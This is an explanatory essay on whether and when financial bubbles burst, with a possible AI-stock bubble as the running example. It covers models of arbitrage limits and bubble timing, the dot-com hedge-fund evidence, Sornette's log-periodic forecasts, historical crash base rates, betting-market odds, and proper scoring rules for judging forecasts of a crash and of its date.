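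Shleifer and Vishny's model concerns an asset that is too cheap, but the same logic applies to one that is too expensive. The asset is worth 1, and pessimistic traders have pushed its price down. Specialist funds invest their 0.2 in it, which holds the price at 0.9. Then the pessimism deepens and the funds lose money. Their clients withdraw some of what is left, so for every 1% the funds lose on the asset, their money shrinks by 1.2% in total. The price drops to 0.76 and the funds have 0.16 left. They have sold about 4% of their holding, even though the asset is certain to rise by 31% from that price.

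In this example, the funds invest everything at the start only if they think the chance of a further fall is below 35%. If they think it is 50%, they hold some cash back, and the price starts further from the true value.

Short sellers have another problem, because their position grows as it loses money. When a $200 share rises to $300, the short position becomes 50% larger while the fund's capital shrinks.

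Some funds can hold out longer because they restrict withdrawals or spread their money over many trades. Investors from other markets could also step in. Shleifer and Vishny replied that long restrictions were uncommon, that lenders could demand repayment even when clients could not withdraw, and that outsiders rarely had the expertise to take over a specialized trade. Their argument is strongest for extreme mispricing, when most specialists have already committed their money. Specialists may therefore be least able to close the gap between price and value when it is widest, so a wider gap doesn't mean that the correction is closer.

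### Knowing about the bubble but not about other investors

Suppose informed investors together have enough money to burst the bubble whenever they like. A standard argument then implies that the bubble can't last. If everyone knows it must end by December, nobody will want to hold the shares in December, so the price will fall in November. Investors who foresee that will sell in October, and so on back to today.

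In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003) showed that this reasoning can fail if investors discover the bubble at different times. In their model, optimistic traders keep pushing up the price after earnings stop justifying it. Informed investors find out one after another, and none knows how many others already know. The price collapses once a large enough share of them have sold.

Suppose informed investors discover the bubble over a period of 12 months, each sells 15 months after finding out, and the bubble bursts when a quarter of them have sold. Those who find out in the first three months sell in time, and the collapse comes in month 18. By then, everyone has known about the bubble for at least six months. But an investor who learned of it in June can't tell whether the bubble started that month or a year earlier, and so doesn't know how soon month 18 will come.

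The 15 months are made up, but in the model the wait follows from a rule for selling. Let *h* be the investor's own estimate of the hazard rate, *G* the growth rate of the price while the bubble lasts, *i* the interest on cash, and *b* the fraction of the price that a burst would wipe out. An investor should sell when

$$h>\frac{G-i}{b}$$

Suppose the $200 share is rising by 3% a month, cash earns 0.3%, and a burst would halve the price. Holding the share for another month earns an extra 2.7% if the bubble survives and loses 50% if it doesn't, so the threshold for the monthly risk of a burst is 0.027/0.5, or 5.4%. An investor who puts that risk at 3% should keep the share, despite being certain that it costs twice what it should.

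Backward reasoning shortens the time investors wait before selling, but not to zero. If investors expect others to sell after 15 months, they will want to sell a little earlier, and the others will anticipate that. But an earlier burst is also smaller, so investors caught in it lose less, which makes waiting more attractive. If opinions are spread out enough, informed investors never burst the bubble, and it lasts until an outside event ends it.

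The model may also explain why a crash can follow minor news. When everyone sees an event on the same day, investors can use it to judge when others may sell, so prices can move far more than the news justifies. The inquiry into Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, may have had this effect in November 2026. But the shares jumped when he returned, which also fits the simpler explanation that investors thought he was worth a lot to the company.

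### What hedge funds did in the dot-com boom

Stanley Druckenmiller ran the $8.2 billion Quantum Fund for the investor George Soros and knew that technology shares were overvalued. As Abreu and Brunnermeier recount, he explained why he had not sold earlier: "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth."

*Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) examined the quarterly holdings of 53 hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000 to find out whether other professionals behaved the same way. When the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, the managers had 31% of their shareholdings in the fifth of Nasdaq companies with the highest prices relative to sales, which made up only 21% of the market.

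The holdings reports omit short positions, so the funds might also have been betting against the companies whose shares they reported owning. Brunnermeier and Nagel compared the funds' monthly returns with those of technology shares and the wider market, and found that most funds had used short positions to reduce their exposure to the market as a whole but remained heavily invested in technology. Specialist short sellers did bet against technology from the summer of 1999, but they held only about 0.3% of hedge fund money.

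In the technology bubble of the late 1990s, both holding technology shares and avoiding them hurt well-known fund managers. In early 1999, Soros's firm bet on a collapse, found it was too early, and in the third quarter raised its technology holdings from less than 20% of its share portfolio to about 60%. Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed the firm's main fund, stayed invested for too long and resigned in April 2000. Julian Robertson's Tiger Management instead sold almost all of its technology shares. Clients withdrew about a quarter of the money in one of its main funds in the last three months of 1999, although Tiger had doubled the notice period for withdrawals to six months. Robertson announced in March 2000, the month of the market's peak, that he would liquidate the fund.

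Tiger's withdrawals closely match Shleifer and Vishny's account, but two firms are too few to test it well. The wider data fit Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, but the managers could also have failed to notice the bubble. The timing of their trades in individual shares makes this less likely. One quarter before a technology share peaked, they owned an average of 0.54% of the company, and by the end of the peak quarter they had cut this to 0.40%. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings would have beaten similar shares by about 4.5% a quarter. But Brunnermeier and Nagel had only 12 quarters of data, so luck may explain part of this.

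A forecaster who correctly dated the Nasdaq's peak would still have been wrong about when most technology shares peaked. In the same data, of 1,019 technology shares that peaked in 1999 or 2000, only 285 did so in the first quarter of 2000, when the index peaked. Another 207 had peaked in the quarter before, and 198 peaked in the third quarter of 2000, after the Nasdaq had fallen.

Griffin, Harris, Shu and Topaloglu studied a broader group of investors in *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011). They too found that hedge funds had bought technology shares most aggressively during the boom. In March 2000 many kinds of institutions sold, while individual investors bought faster than before. The economists regard this as support for Abreu and Brunnermeier, since professionals seem to have held on until many of them sold together. The same trading pattern would also fit a theory in which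 bad news about technology companies reached professionals first.

### A formula for the date

Didier Sornette, a professor at ETH Zurich, thinks prices can be used to estimate roughly when a bubble will end. He builds on the same trade-off as Blanchard and Watson: if the hazard rate rises, the price has to grow faster to keep investors in. At a hazard rate of 21% a month, the excess in the earlier example would have to grow by 27% a month instead of 3.8%. An accelerating price may therefore be a sign that the hazard rate is rising.

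Sornette developed a model of this kind with Anders Johansen and Olivier Ledoit, in which the hazard rate shoots up as a particular date approaches. Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2011), in *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model*, wrote that researchers had applied it successfully to many bubbles. Its best-known part is the log-periodic power law, a formula for the price *P* at time *t*:

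$$\ln P=A+B\,|t-t_c|^{\alpha}+C\,|t-t_c|^{\alpha}\cos\left(\omega\ln|t-t_c|+\phi\right)$$

The most important number is *t_c*, the most likely end of the bubble. Steady growth would make the logarithm of the price a straight line. With a negative *B* and an *α* between 0 and 1, the second term makes the logarithm climb ever more steeply as the end approaches. The last term adds waves that get progressively shorter. If *ω* is about 9, each wave is half as long as the one before, so the crests might come 16, 8, 4 and 2 months before the end. An analyst who sees the first few crests can estimate the date on which they converge.

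The formula has seven adjustable numbers, so it can follow many price charts that have nothing to do with a bubble. *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (2010) objected that researchers rarely tested how well the formula fitted and usually didn't report how sensitive their results were to small changes in the numbers. It also noted that some of the patterns had preceded a gentle decline, or even a further rise, instead of a crash.

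### Sealed forecasts and their results

Researchers who look for a pattern in past crashes can keep adjusting their method until it fits them. To avoid this, Sornette's group began the Financial Bubble Experiment in November 2009. They saved their forecasts in files but at first published only a digital fingerprint of each file, a string of characters that changes if the file changes. Six months later they released the files, so anyone could check that they had not changed or left out any forecasts.

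Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2010) were testing whether they could identify bubbles before they ended and whether they could forecast the end better than chance. In the second volume of *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, they compared identifying a bubble to diagnosing cancer, and forecasting its end to estimating how long the patient will live.

The group scanned thousands of price series every week and fitted the formula to many overlapping stretches of each one. They discarded implausible fits, and repeated the procedure on artificial data that resembled the originals. The spread of estimated end dates then gave them a window with a stated 60% chance of containing the end, and a wider one with a 90% chance. Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009), in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, later added these results for the first four forecasts:

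| Asset | 60% window | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian shares | 27 October to 29 November 2009 | Growth stopped in the window; an 11% fall came about two weeks after the 90% window closed |
| European company bonds | 27 October 2009 to 16 January 2010 | Growth had slowed one to two months before the forecast; the largest later fall was 0.7% |
| Gold | 5 November 2009 to 25 February 2010 | A 13% fall began in the window |
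| Cotton | 31 December 2009 to 16 March 2010 | A 12% fall began in the window, but the price recovered and the group thought the bubble was continuing |

The group counted Brazil and gold as successes, the bonds as a bubble that had ended just too early, and cotton as a partial success or failure. Reporting the poor results alongside the good ones was a strength, but the group had not defined in advance what would count as the end of a bubble. They accepted any "change of regime", which could mean a crash or just slower growth, and admitted that they would have liked a precise definition of success.

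None of the four falls exceeded 13%, whereas most people who predict a burst have a halving in mind. Sornette and colleagues acknowledged that they were studying moderate bubbles, because great ones come only once or twice a decade and testing forecasts of them would take too long. The successes were also less final than they looked. On 12 May 2010, less than two weeks after reporting that gold's bubble had ended, the group listed gold as a bubble again, this time priced in Swiss francs.

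A warning sign for the bond forecast was that the formula fitted only 11 of the 619 stretches of data the group tried, compared with 69 of 212 for Brazil. After the results came in, the group said a newly developed "bubble index" would have led them to drop the bond forecast. Adding the index may have improved the method, but it also meant that the next round tested a slightly different method.

In the third, much larger round of *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) identified 27 bubbles and gave end dates for 25. They then graded each date 1, 0 or −1, with a score they called "somewhat subjective". At least 15 of the 25 dates received a 1 and at least three a −1, which looks like strong evidence for the method.

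But the forecasts were not independent. At least 20 of the 25 assets had a major correction within three days of 10 November 2010, the last day of data before the forecast. One fall across many markets can make a whole set of forecasts look good, so those 20 results are closer to one success than to 20. Among the assets without that correction, F5 Networks scored 1 for its date, the main Indonesian share index scored 0, and Starbucks and United Rentals each scored −1.

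The method has also caused disputes among its inventors. In 2002 Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou applied a related formula to the falling American market and predicted another severe decline that would last into 2004. Shares instead began a long recovery in March 2003. Johansen attacked their work in *Comment on recent claims by Sornette and Zhou*, partly because they had dropped a limit on the exponent in the formula. They replied in *The US 2000-2003 Market Descent* that this limit was less useful for detecting bubbles than one on *ω*. Whoever was right about the mathematics, if experts can change the limits after seeing the prices, only forecasts with rules fixed in advance are a fair test.

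In 2011 Sornette and colleagues told critics that several of the problems arose because the research had moved so quickly, and they set out what they considered best practice. Their experiment is still a better test than most bubble forecasts get, because it had dates, probabilities and a complete record. It gives some support to the claim that accelerating prices tend to pause or fall within months, but it doesn't show that anyone can date a major crash.

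### Dates from cash running out

Another way to predict the date is to estimate when companies will run out of money. In "Burning Up", a Barron's cover story of 20 March 2000, Jack Willoughby reported that at least 51 of 207 internet companies would use up their cash within 12 months. He expected that many of them would be unable to raise more, and wrote that the bubble would burst for scores of companies before the end of the year.

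This was one of the best-timed warnings of the dot-com boom, although the Nasdaq had peaked ten days earlier. It was based on published accounts, which showed how much cash each company had and how quickly it was spending it. The story may have helped bring prices down by giving thousands of investors the same reason to sell on the same day, as in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, so it is hard to say how much of its success was foresight.

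But a company can run out of cash without going bankrupt. Willoughby named the online grocer Peapod, the music seller CDNow and the health site drkoop.com among the companies likely to run short soon. The supermarket group Ahold rescued Peapod within weeks, the media company Bertelsmann bought CDNow that summer, and drkoop.com survived until December 2001, well beyond the 12 months.

All such dates depend on how much new money comes in. If a company or industry has *C* in hand, spends *s* per quarter and takes in *f* of revenue and new funding, its money will last for

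$$\text{quarters left}=\frac{C}{s-f}$$

Cash of $60 billion lasts six quarters if spending is $10 billion a quarter and nothing comes in. It lasts 12 quarters if $5 billion comes in each quarter, and it never runs out if $10 billion does. If spending doubles and nothing comes in, the cash lasts three quarters.

Ed Zitron's date of February 2027 comes from Jon Sakoda's six-quarter estimate, which has this form. Zitron also passed on a second estimate, that the money would last until 2028 without OpenAI and Anthropic. If all the companies were drawing on the same pool, those two were taking between 37% and 56% of it. The date therefore depended heavily on whether OpenAI and Anthropic could find money elsewhere.

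By 6 December 2026, more than five of the six quarters had passed. At least one of the two companies, Anthropic, had used an IPO to raise money outside the venture funds that Sakoda was counting. Funding was tighter than a year before, but the industry as a whole was not close to running out of money.

Sakoda's statement about venture funds may still be correct. To infer a collapse from it, Zitron also had to assume that nobody else would supply the money, which had already proved false for Anthropic. A judge should therefore record the February date as open but unlikely to be met.

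Zitron also gave a much nearer date for the data center company CoreWeave, which he called a time bomb. He wrote that a site in Denton, Texas, had to be ready by October 2025 because OpenAI's payments and the repayments on a multibillion-dollar loan were both due to start then. This date had a firmer basis than the six quarters because it came from specific contracts. But October 2025 passed without a collapse at CoreWeave. Companies that miss a deadline can often renegotiate, and their lenders may prefer a delay to a bankruptcy.

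### What makes a date more than a guess

A forecaster who wants to defend a date should be able to explain four things:

- **What happens on that date.** A loan falling due is a reason to expect trouble in a particular month. A price that is twice too high is not.
- **Why nobody will postpone it.** New investors, a buyer or a patient lender can all move the date.
- **Why prices won't fall sooner.** If investors can see the deadline too, they may sell months ahead, so a credible deadline is often better read as the latest date than as the most likely one.
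- **How much the event raises the risk.** The forecaster should compare the chance of a burst in that period with the chance in an ordinary one, and say how well the same method has worked before.

The analyst who expects lenders to run out of patience could base a forecast on a large loan. Suppose a data center company must refinance by the end of June 2027. The analyst sees a 40% chance that lenders will refuse and a 50% chance that a refusal would bring down AI shares that quarter, which gives a 20% chance of a burst from this cause. If the ordinary hazard rate is 3% a month, the total chance for the quarter rises from about 9% to 27%. That is three times the usual risk and worth warning about, but there is still a 73% chance that the quarter will pass without a burst.

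## Setting a benchmark for the chance of a crash

The ordinary risk of 3% a month in the last example was an assumption. To judge a real forecast, a reader needs a figure based on evidence, because predicting a crash with a 5% chance takes more insight than predicting one with a 50% chance. The figure can come from past booms or from prices on betting sites on the day of the forecast.

A base rate is the share of similar past cases in which an event followed. Calculating one for a crash means choosing which booms to compare with, how large a fall counts as a crash, and how long to wait for it. Two well-known studies made different choices, and the share of booms that ended in a crash was about half in one and between 4% and 15% in the other.

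### Industries that doubled

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, tested Eugene Fama's claim that nobody has found a reliable way to identify bubbles. They divided American companies into 48 industries and looked for every case from 1928 to 2012 in which an industry's shares had returned at least 100% in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. The shares had to have risen by at least 50% over five years, so that a recovery from a slump would not count as a boom. They defined a crash as a drawdown of at least 40% within the next two years.

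They found 40 run-ups, of which 21 crashed. Software shares, for example, first qualified in March 1999, rose another 59% in 11 months, and then lost 60%. Greenwood and colleagues repeated the count with smaller and larger run-ups, and with industries outside the United States from 1987 to 2012:

| Two-year rise of at least | US run-ups | Crashed | Run-ups elsewhere | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
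| No minimum | All periods | 14% | All periods | 24% |
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |

An American industry that had doubled was almost four times as likely to crash as an industry in an ordinary period. In other countries, such an industry was only about twice as likely to crash, because crashes were more common there to begin with.

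The paper lists the largest drawdown for each of the 40 American industries. Within two years, 31 fell by at least 20%, 22 by at least 30%, 21 by at least 40% and 18 by at least 50%. Raising the threshold for a crash from 30% to 50% lowers the benchmark only from 55% to 45%, because only four industries had a largest fall between those two sizes. A 20% threshold raises the benchmark to 78%. Compared with that figure, Peter Wildeford's 30% chance of a 20% fall within three years looks low, although he required AI to drive the fall, and AI shares may not have qualified as a run-up when he wrote.

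A high chance of a crash did not mean low returns on average. The 21 industries that crashed lost 42% over two years and the other 19 gained 46%, so the losses and gains almost cancelled out. Someone who sold every industry that had doubled and bought the wider market would have done no better over two years than someone who held on. Fama was therefore right about average returns at this threshold. Returns after run-ups of 125% or more were worse than the market's, but there were too few cases to rule out chance.

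Even the crashes were hard to profit from. After first qualifying, the 21 industries that crashed took six months on average to peak, and rose by another 30% in that time. Precious metals rose by 108%.

The 40 cases are also not independent, because the crashes came in about eight clusters, including four industries in 1928 and 1929 and five in 1999 and 2000. The margin of error is therefore larger than the 15 or so percentage points either way that 40 independent cases would give.

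### Whether AI shares belong in the group

A forecaster who uses the 53% figure has to show that AI shares qualify. If an industry's shares rise by 110% in two years while the market rises by 30%, its lead is only 80 points, so it belongs in the 75% row, where 36% crashed. Nvidia's record close in October 2026 was about twice its price at the end of January 2025, but the wider market had also risen, so Nvidia's lead over those 20 months was less than 100 points. Nvidia is also a single company, and single shares are more volatile than industries.

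The industry categories are also a problem, because they can divide one boom into several. The dot-com boom appears in the American data as separate run-ups in software, hardware, electronic equipment and measuring equipment. An AI boom would be split similarly, and chip shares might qualify as a run-up when software shares did not.

Greenwood and colleagues also found that, in the run-ups that crashed, prices had become more volatile and accelerated more, young companies' shares had risen more than old ones', and more companies had issued new shares. Sales growth did not help distinguish these run-ups from the others in the American data, but it helped somewhat in the international data. Nvidia's doubling revenue is therefore a weak reason to choose a lower base rate, while the surge in share issuance that Owen Lamont described is a reason to choose a higher one.

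But each extra condition leaves fewer cases. Only 15 American industries ever rose by 150%, and requiring heavy share issuance as well might leave a handful. A judge should choose the group of past booms before calculating the chance of a crash, since it is easy to find a group that supports almost any figure.

### National markets that doubled

In *Bubble Investing* (2015), William Goetzmann, a finance professor at Yale, studied about 40 national stock markets between 1900 and 2014. He found 72 cases in which a market at least doubled in a single calendar year. The following year, six doubled again and only three lost half their value: Argentina in 1977, Austria in 1924 and Poland in 1994. Five years after the end of the boom year, 11 were at less than half their level at that time, and 19 had more than doubled.

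Goetzmann also tried a looser definition of a boom, a doubling over three years, to include the American booms of the 1920s and 1990s. This gave 460 periods, many of them overlapping. After 21 of them, the market halved within a year. In 47 of the 451 cases with enough later data, or about 10%, it was below half its end-of-boom level after five years.

These chances are low but higher than usual. Markets halved in about 2% of all years, and in 4% of years that followed a one-year doubling. Goetzmann concluded that bubbles are rare and that investors who sell after every boom give up too much. *Bubbles for Fama* and *Bubble Investing* agree that booms raise the risk of a crash, and disagree mainly about how high that risk gets.

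Much of the gap comes from different definitions of a crash. Goetzmann compared prices at the end of the boom year with prices exactly one or five years later. Greenwood and colleagues counted any large fall from a peak, even if the peak came after the boom year. Brazil's market doubled in 2003, rose to almost five times its 2003 level by 2007, and lost more than half its value in 2008. Goetzmann's five-year count includes it among the markets that doubled again.

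The paper gives year-end levels for all 72 markets, so a reader can apply other definitions to the same booms:

| What counts as a crash | Markets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Below half the boom-year level after exactly one year | 3 | 4% |
| Below half the boom-year level after exactly five years | 11 | 15% |
| Below half the boom-year level at any year-end within five years | 18 | 25% |
| 40% below the highest year-end level so far, within two years | 15 | 21% |
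| 40% below the highest year-end level so far, within five years | 30 | 42% |

Changing the definition alone can move the answer from 4% to 42%. The fourth row is closest to Greenwood and colleagues' rule. Its 21% would probably be higher with monthly prices, because year-end prices miss falls that reverse within the year.

The rest of the gap probably comes from the kinds of booms each study counted. A national market contains many industries, which seldom all collapse together. Also, some of Goetzmann's booms were recoveries from earlier crashes, which the five-year condition in the industry study was meant to exclude. Seven of the 72 booms were in 1933, as markets recovered from the Depression, and of those seven markets only Chile's fell below half its boom-year level in the next five years.

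Industries are the closer comparison for a forecast about chip shares. Someone who predicts a collapse of the whole American stock market should start from Goetzmann's much lower figures, especially because the S&P 500 had not come close to doubling in a year.

### Changing the length of the window

Few forecasts have a window of exactly two years. If the risk is the same every month, a probability *P* over *n* months can be converted to one over *m* months:

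$$P_m=1-(1-P_n)^{m/n}$$

For the American industries that doubled, the two-year chance of a crash was 53%, so the chance of no crash was 47%. The one-year chance is then

$$1-0.47^{12/24}\approx 0.31$$

or 31%. Simply halving 53% would give 26.5%, which is too low, because two years at that risk add up to only 46%. The same formula gives a monthly risk of 3.1%, close to the 3% in the earlier examples.

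| Two-year chance | Three months | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% (any US industry) | 2% | 7% | 31% |
| 36% (up 75%) | 5% | 20% | 67% |
| 53% (up 100%) | 9% | 31% | 85% |
| 80% (up 150%) | 18% | 55% | 98% |

Both studies provide a check on the assumption of constant risk. In Goetzmann's data, 21% of markets fell 40% from a peak within two years. At a constant risk, that implies 44% within five years. The actual figure was 42%, so the formula worked well.

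The formula worked less well for the first year after an industry doubled. At the 12-month mark, eight of the 40 American industries (20%) were at least 40% below their peak, compared with a predicted 31%. A few others may have fallen that far earlier in the year and recovered, but the formula probably still overstates the early risk. A 40% fall takes time, and many of these industries had not yet peaked. Where a study reports counts for the right window, a judge should use those instead.

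Even in the group with a 53% chance of a crash over two years, the converted chance within eight weeks is under 6%, so Gary Marcus's "days or weeks" was an extremely bold claim. The forum commenter's 80% chance within five years is close to the 85% for that group but far above the 31% for an ordinary industry, so how well it fits the benchmark depends on whether AI shares belonged among the large run-ups.

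### Prices on betting sites

A base rate from past booms leaves out everything particular to AI. Betting prices can reflect it, because traders can consider Nvidia's orders, interest rates and anything else they know. On Polymarket's contract for an AI bubble burst by the end of 2026, a price of 6 cents implies a chance of roughly 6%.

The contract stood at 24% in mid-May, according to Polymarket, and at 20.4% on 16 June, according to ClearMarket. It was near 12% in August and 6% on 10 October, four days after Nvidia's peak. Two earlier versions, with deadlines in December 2025 and March 2026, are listed at 0% on Accrue, a site that tracks betting markets.

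The price of a contract with a fixed deadline should fall as time runs out, even if the monthly risk stays the same. In mid-May, with seven and a half months left, a price of 24% implied a risk of about 3.6% a month. At the same monthly risk, the price on 10 October should have been about 9%. The passage of time therefore accounts for about four fifths of the fall from 24% to 6%. The rest suggests that traders became only somewhat more confident before the sell-off, with the implied risk dropping to 2.3% a month.

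The 6% price was also in line with past booms. From 10 October to the end of the year, the chance of a 40% fall would be about 2% for an ordinary American industry and 8% for one that had doubled. The comparison is rough because the contract requires several events, and one of them, the halving of Super Micro's shares, had arguably already happened.

### What a low price shows after a crash

The contract priced near 6% had not paid out by 6 December. A crash would not prove that traders were wrong, because events with a 6% chance happen about once in 17 times. It would be some evidence against them, since a crash is five times as likely if the true chance is 30% as it is at 6%. To find out whether prices near 6% are generally too low, a judge would have to collect many such contracts on unrelated events and count how many paid out.

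Traders also could not have known on 10 October about Jensen Huang's brief departure or OpenAI's missed target. A benchmark should include only what people could know when the forecaster wrote. EconoTimes' *Kalshi 2026 S&P 500 8,000 Odds Fall to 6%* (2026) shows how quickly odds can change. On 13 October, traders on Kalshi gave the S&P 500 a 72% chance of passing 8,000 during 2026, which required a rise of only about 2% from its level a week earlier. By 20 November, the odds had fallen to 6%. Someone who first warned of a large fall in late November deserves much less credit than someone who did so in early October.

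Traders in contracts on Nvidia's share price expected the shares to end October near $224, but the price was $204.64 (Thoelcke, 2026, *Polymarket Traders Missed Nvidia's October Drop. Here's What They Predict for November*). On 2 November they put the chance that the shares would touch $160 that month at 7%, and by 20 November the price had dropped to $124.50. Both misses came from the same sell-off, so they count for less than two separate errors would. Across 467 earlier Nvidia contracts, the outcome that traders favored was right 78.8% of the time. That would be a good record if the favorites had typically been priced at 79%, but not if they had been priced at 90%.

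Some of these markets are too small for a judge to learn much from their prices. One of the November contracts on Nvidia had only $102.50 of trading. The bubble contract was larger, with about $2.3 million of total trading by mid-June, but ClearMarket listed only 235 traders and about $15,000 of liquidity, the money available to trade against. A single trader with a few thousand dollars could probably have moved the price. Some buyers may also have owned AI shares and wanted insurance, so they might knowingly have paid more than the contract was worth.

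Other traders may have known more than the public. The Defiant's *Bubblemaps Flags Bets Ahead of Huang’s Nvidia Return* (2026) reported that 16 newly funded Polymarket accounts made about $350,000 by betting on Huang's return. Public records confirmed individual bets but did not establish that anyone had inside information. If someone did, a price just before the announcement would be an unfairly hard benchmark for an outside forecaster.

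The contract's strict terms limit its use even more than thin trading does. On 20 November chip shares were down about 43%, yet the contract had probably not paid out. A forecast of a 40% fall in chip shares would have been right, but the contract's 6% price would have understated the chance of such a fall. The price of a contract on a severe event sets only a lower limit on the chance of a milder event that must also happen if the severe one does.

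### A benchmark for the analyst's forecast

Suppose the analyst who expects AI shares to halve before the end of 2027 made the forecast in early December 2026, almost 13 months before the deadline. Of the 40 American industries that doubled, 18 (45%) fell by at least half within two years. Converting that rate to 13 months gives a benchmark of about 28%. If the analyst's "probably" means at least 50%, the forecast puts the risk at nearly twice the benchmark, or higher.

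Chip shares were already well below their June record, which raises the chance of a halving, because shares that are 20% down need to lose only another 37.5% to be 50% down. The analyst's stricter version lowers the chance, because it requires the index to stay at least 50% down for 60 trading days. The analyst should write down the benchmark and the adjustments for these two factors next to the forecast, before anyone knows the result.

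## Scoring the event and the date, together and apart

The analyst gave a halving of AI shares at least a 50% chance, against a benchmark of about 28%. The analyst's forecast will have been better than the benchmark if the shares halve in time, and worse if they don't. A scoring rule measures the difference, and can also separate skill at predicting whether a bubble will burst from skill at predicting when.

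Suppose that three forecasters wrote down these probabilities at the end of 2024:

| Forecaster | Burst in 2025 | Burst in 2026 | Burst in 2027 | No burst by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sure of 2025 | 90% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| B, unsure | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| C, a sceptic | 5% | 5% | 5% | 85% |

Suppose also that the bubble bursts in 2026, which was still undecided on 6 December of that year. A was almost certain of a burst but expected it a year too early, while C thought there would probably be no burst. Whether A or C did better depends on the scoring rule.

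### Why a rule should reward honesty

B thinks there is a 60% chance of a burst by the end of 2027. Suppose a judge awards points equal to the probability B reported for the outcome that occurs. An honest report of 60% earns B 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52 points on average. A report of 100% earns 0.60 on average, so B does better by exaggerating.

Under a proper scoring rule, nobody can expect to gain by misreporting. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write *S*(*P*, *Q*) for the average score of a forecaster who reports the probabilities *P* but believes *Q*. If higher scores are better, a rule is proper when

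$$S(Q,Q)\ge S(P,Q)$$

for every *P* and *Q*. It is strictly proper if every report other than *Q* has a lower average.

The log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is strictly proper. If B reports a probability *q* of a burst, B's average log score is

$$0.6\ln q+0.4\ln(1-q)$$

This average is highest at *q* = 0.6, where its slope, 0.6/*q* − 0.4/(1 − *q*), is zero. Reporting 60% gives B an average of −0.67, and reporting 90% gives −0.98.

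An improper rule can rank the wrong forecaster first even if everyone is honest. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) simulated 10,000 products that break down after some months. Two of their forecasters had the same information, but one used it correctly and the other always expected breakdowns too soon. The log score ranked the correct forecaster first, while a rule like the imaginary judge's ranked the one who was always early higher.

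### Splitting the log score

A gave a burst in 2026 a 4% chance, so A's log score is ln 0.04, or −3.22. B scores −1.61 and C −3.00. A scores slightly worse than C, the sceptic, even though A put the overall chance of a burst at 96%.

The log score can be split to show why. Let *T* be the year of the burst and *H* the last year of the forecast. For the bubble to burst in year *t*, it has to burst by *H*, and the year has to be *t* rather than another:

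$$P(T=t)=P(T\le H)\times P(T=t\mid T\le H)$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln P(T=t)=\ln P(T\le H)+\ln P(T=t\mid T\le H)$$

| Forecaster | Whether | When | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.04 | −3.18 | −3.22 |
| B | −0.51 | −1.10 | −1.61 |
| C | −1.90 | −1.10 | −3.00 |

A easily beats C on whether the bubble would burst but loses to C by even more on when. C treated the three years as equally likely, so its date score of −1.10 is what anyone would get without favoring a year. If A had also spread its 96% evenly over the three years, its overall score would have improved to −1.14, beating B.

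If the bubble doesn't burst by the end of 2027, there is no date to score, so each forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to no burst: −3.22 for A, −0.92 for B and −0.16 for C.

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, notes that only the log score respects conditional probability in this way. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, proved a related result for betting markets that run on a scoring rule. The logarithmic rule is the only one that lets a trader bet on the date, given a burst, without changing the market's probability of a burst.

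Using the whole log score when the bubble bursts, but ignoring the forecast when it doesn't, favors forecasts that overstate the chance of a burst. Holzmann and Klar (2016) explain this problem in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*. Under such a rule, C could report 33% for each year and nothing for "no burst". That would raise C's score from −3.00 to −1.10 if the bubble burst, with no penalty if it didn't. The "when" score avoids this problem because it divides by the forecaster's total probability of a burst. Holzmann and Klar also show that adding a proper score for "whether" to a proper score for "when" gives a proper rule for the whole forecast.

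### Credit for a near miss

The Brier score adds up the squared errors over all the outcomes:

$$\text{Brier}=\sum_{i}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the probability given to an outcome, and *o* is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. A scores 0.9² + 0.96² + 0.02² + 0.04² ≈ 1.73, B scores 0.88, and C scores 1.63. MacKay halves the Brier score and reverses its sign, so published figures are directly comparable only if they use the same convention.

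A again finishes last. Neither the log score nor the Brier score depends on the order of the years, so A would have got the same result by putting the 90% on "no burst" and the 4% on 2025. The Brier score also doesn't divide into "whether" and "when" parts that add up to the total. C's squared errors for the two are 0.72 and 0.67, which don't add up to 1.63.

The ranked probability score does use the order. It compares cumulative probabilities, as in the definition given by *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022):

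$$\text{RPS}=\sum_{i}\left(\sum_{j\le i}p_j-\sum_{j\le i}o_j\right)^2$$

In effect, the judge asks each forecaster whether the bubble will have burst by the end of each year from 2025 to 2027, then adds up the squared errors. If it bursts in 2026, the correct answers are no, yes and yes.

| Forecaster | By end of 2025 | By end of 2026 | By end of 2027 | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8100 | 0.0036 | 0.0016 | 0.82 |
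| B | 0.0400 | 0.3600 | 0.1600 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.0025 | 0.8100 | 0.7225 | 1.54 |

A now beats the sceptic comfortably. Whether a near miss earns credit depends on the rule, so a judge who chooses the rule after the burst can also choose the winner. This rule gives only limited credit for a near miss. If the bubble had burst in 2027, A would have scored 1.70 and C only 0.74, partly because the rule treats "no burst by the end of 2027" as just one step later than 2027.

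The columns show who could have relied on each forecast. A fund that needed to know whether the bubble would burst by the end of 2026 would have benefited from A's forecast, but a short seller who could hold a position only until December 2025 would have lost money by following it.

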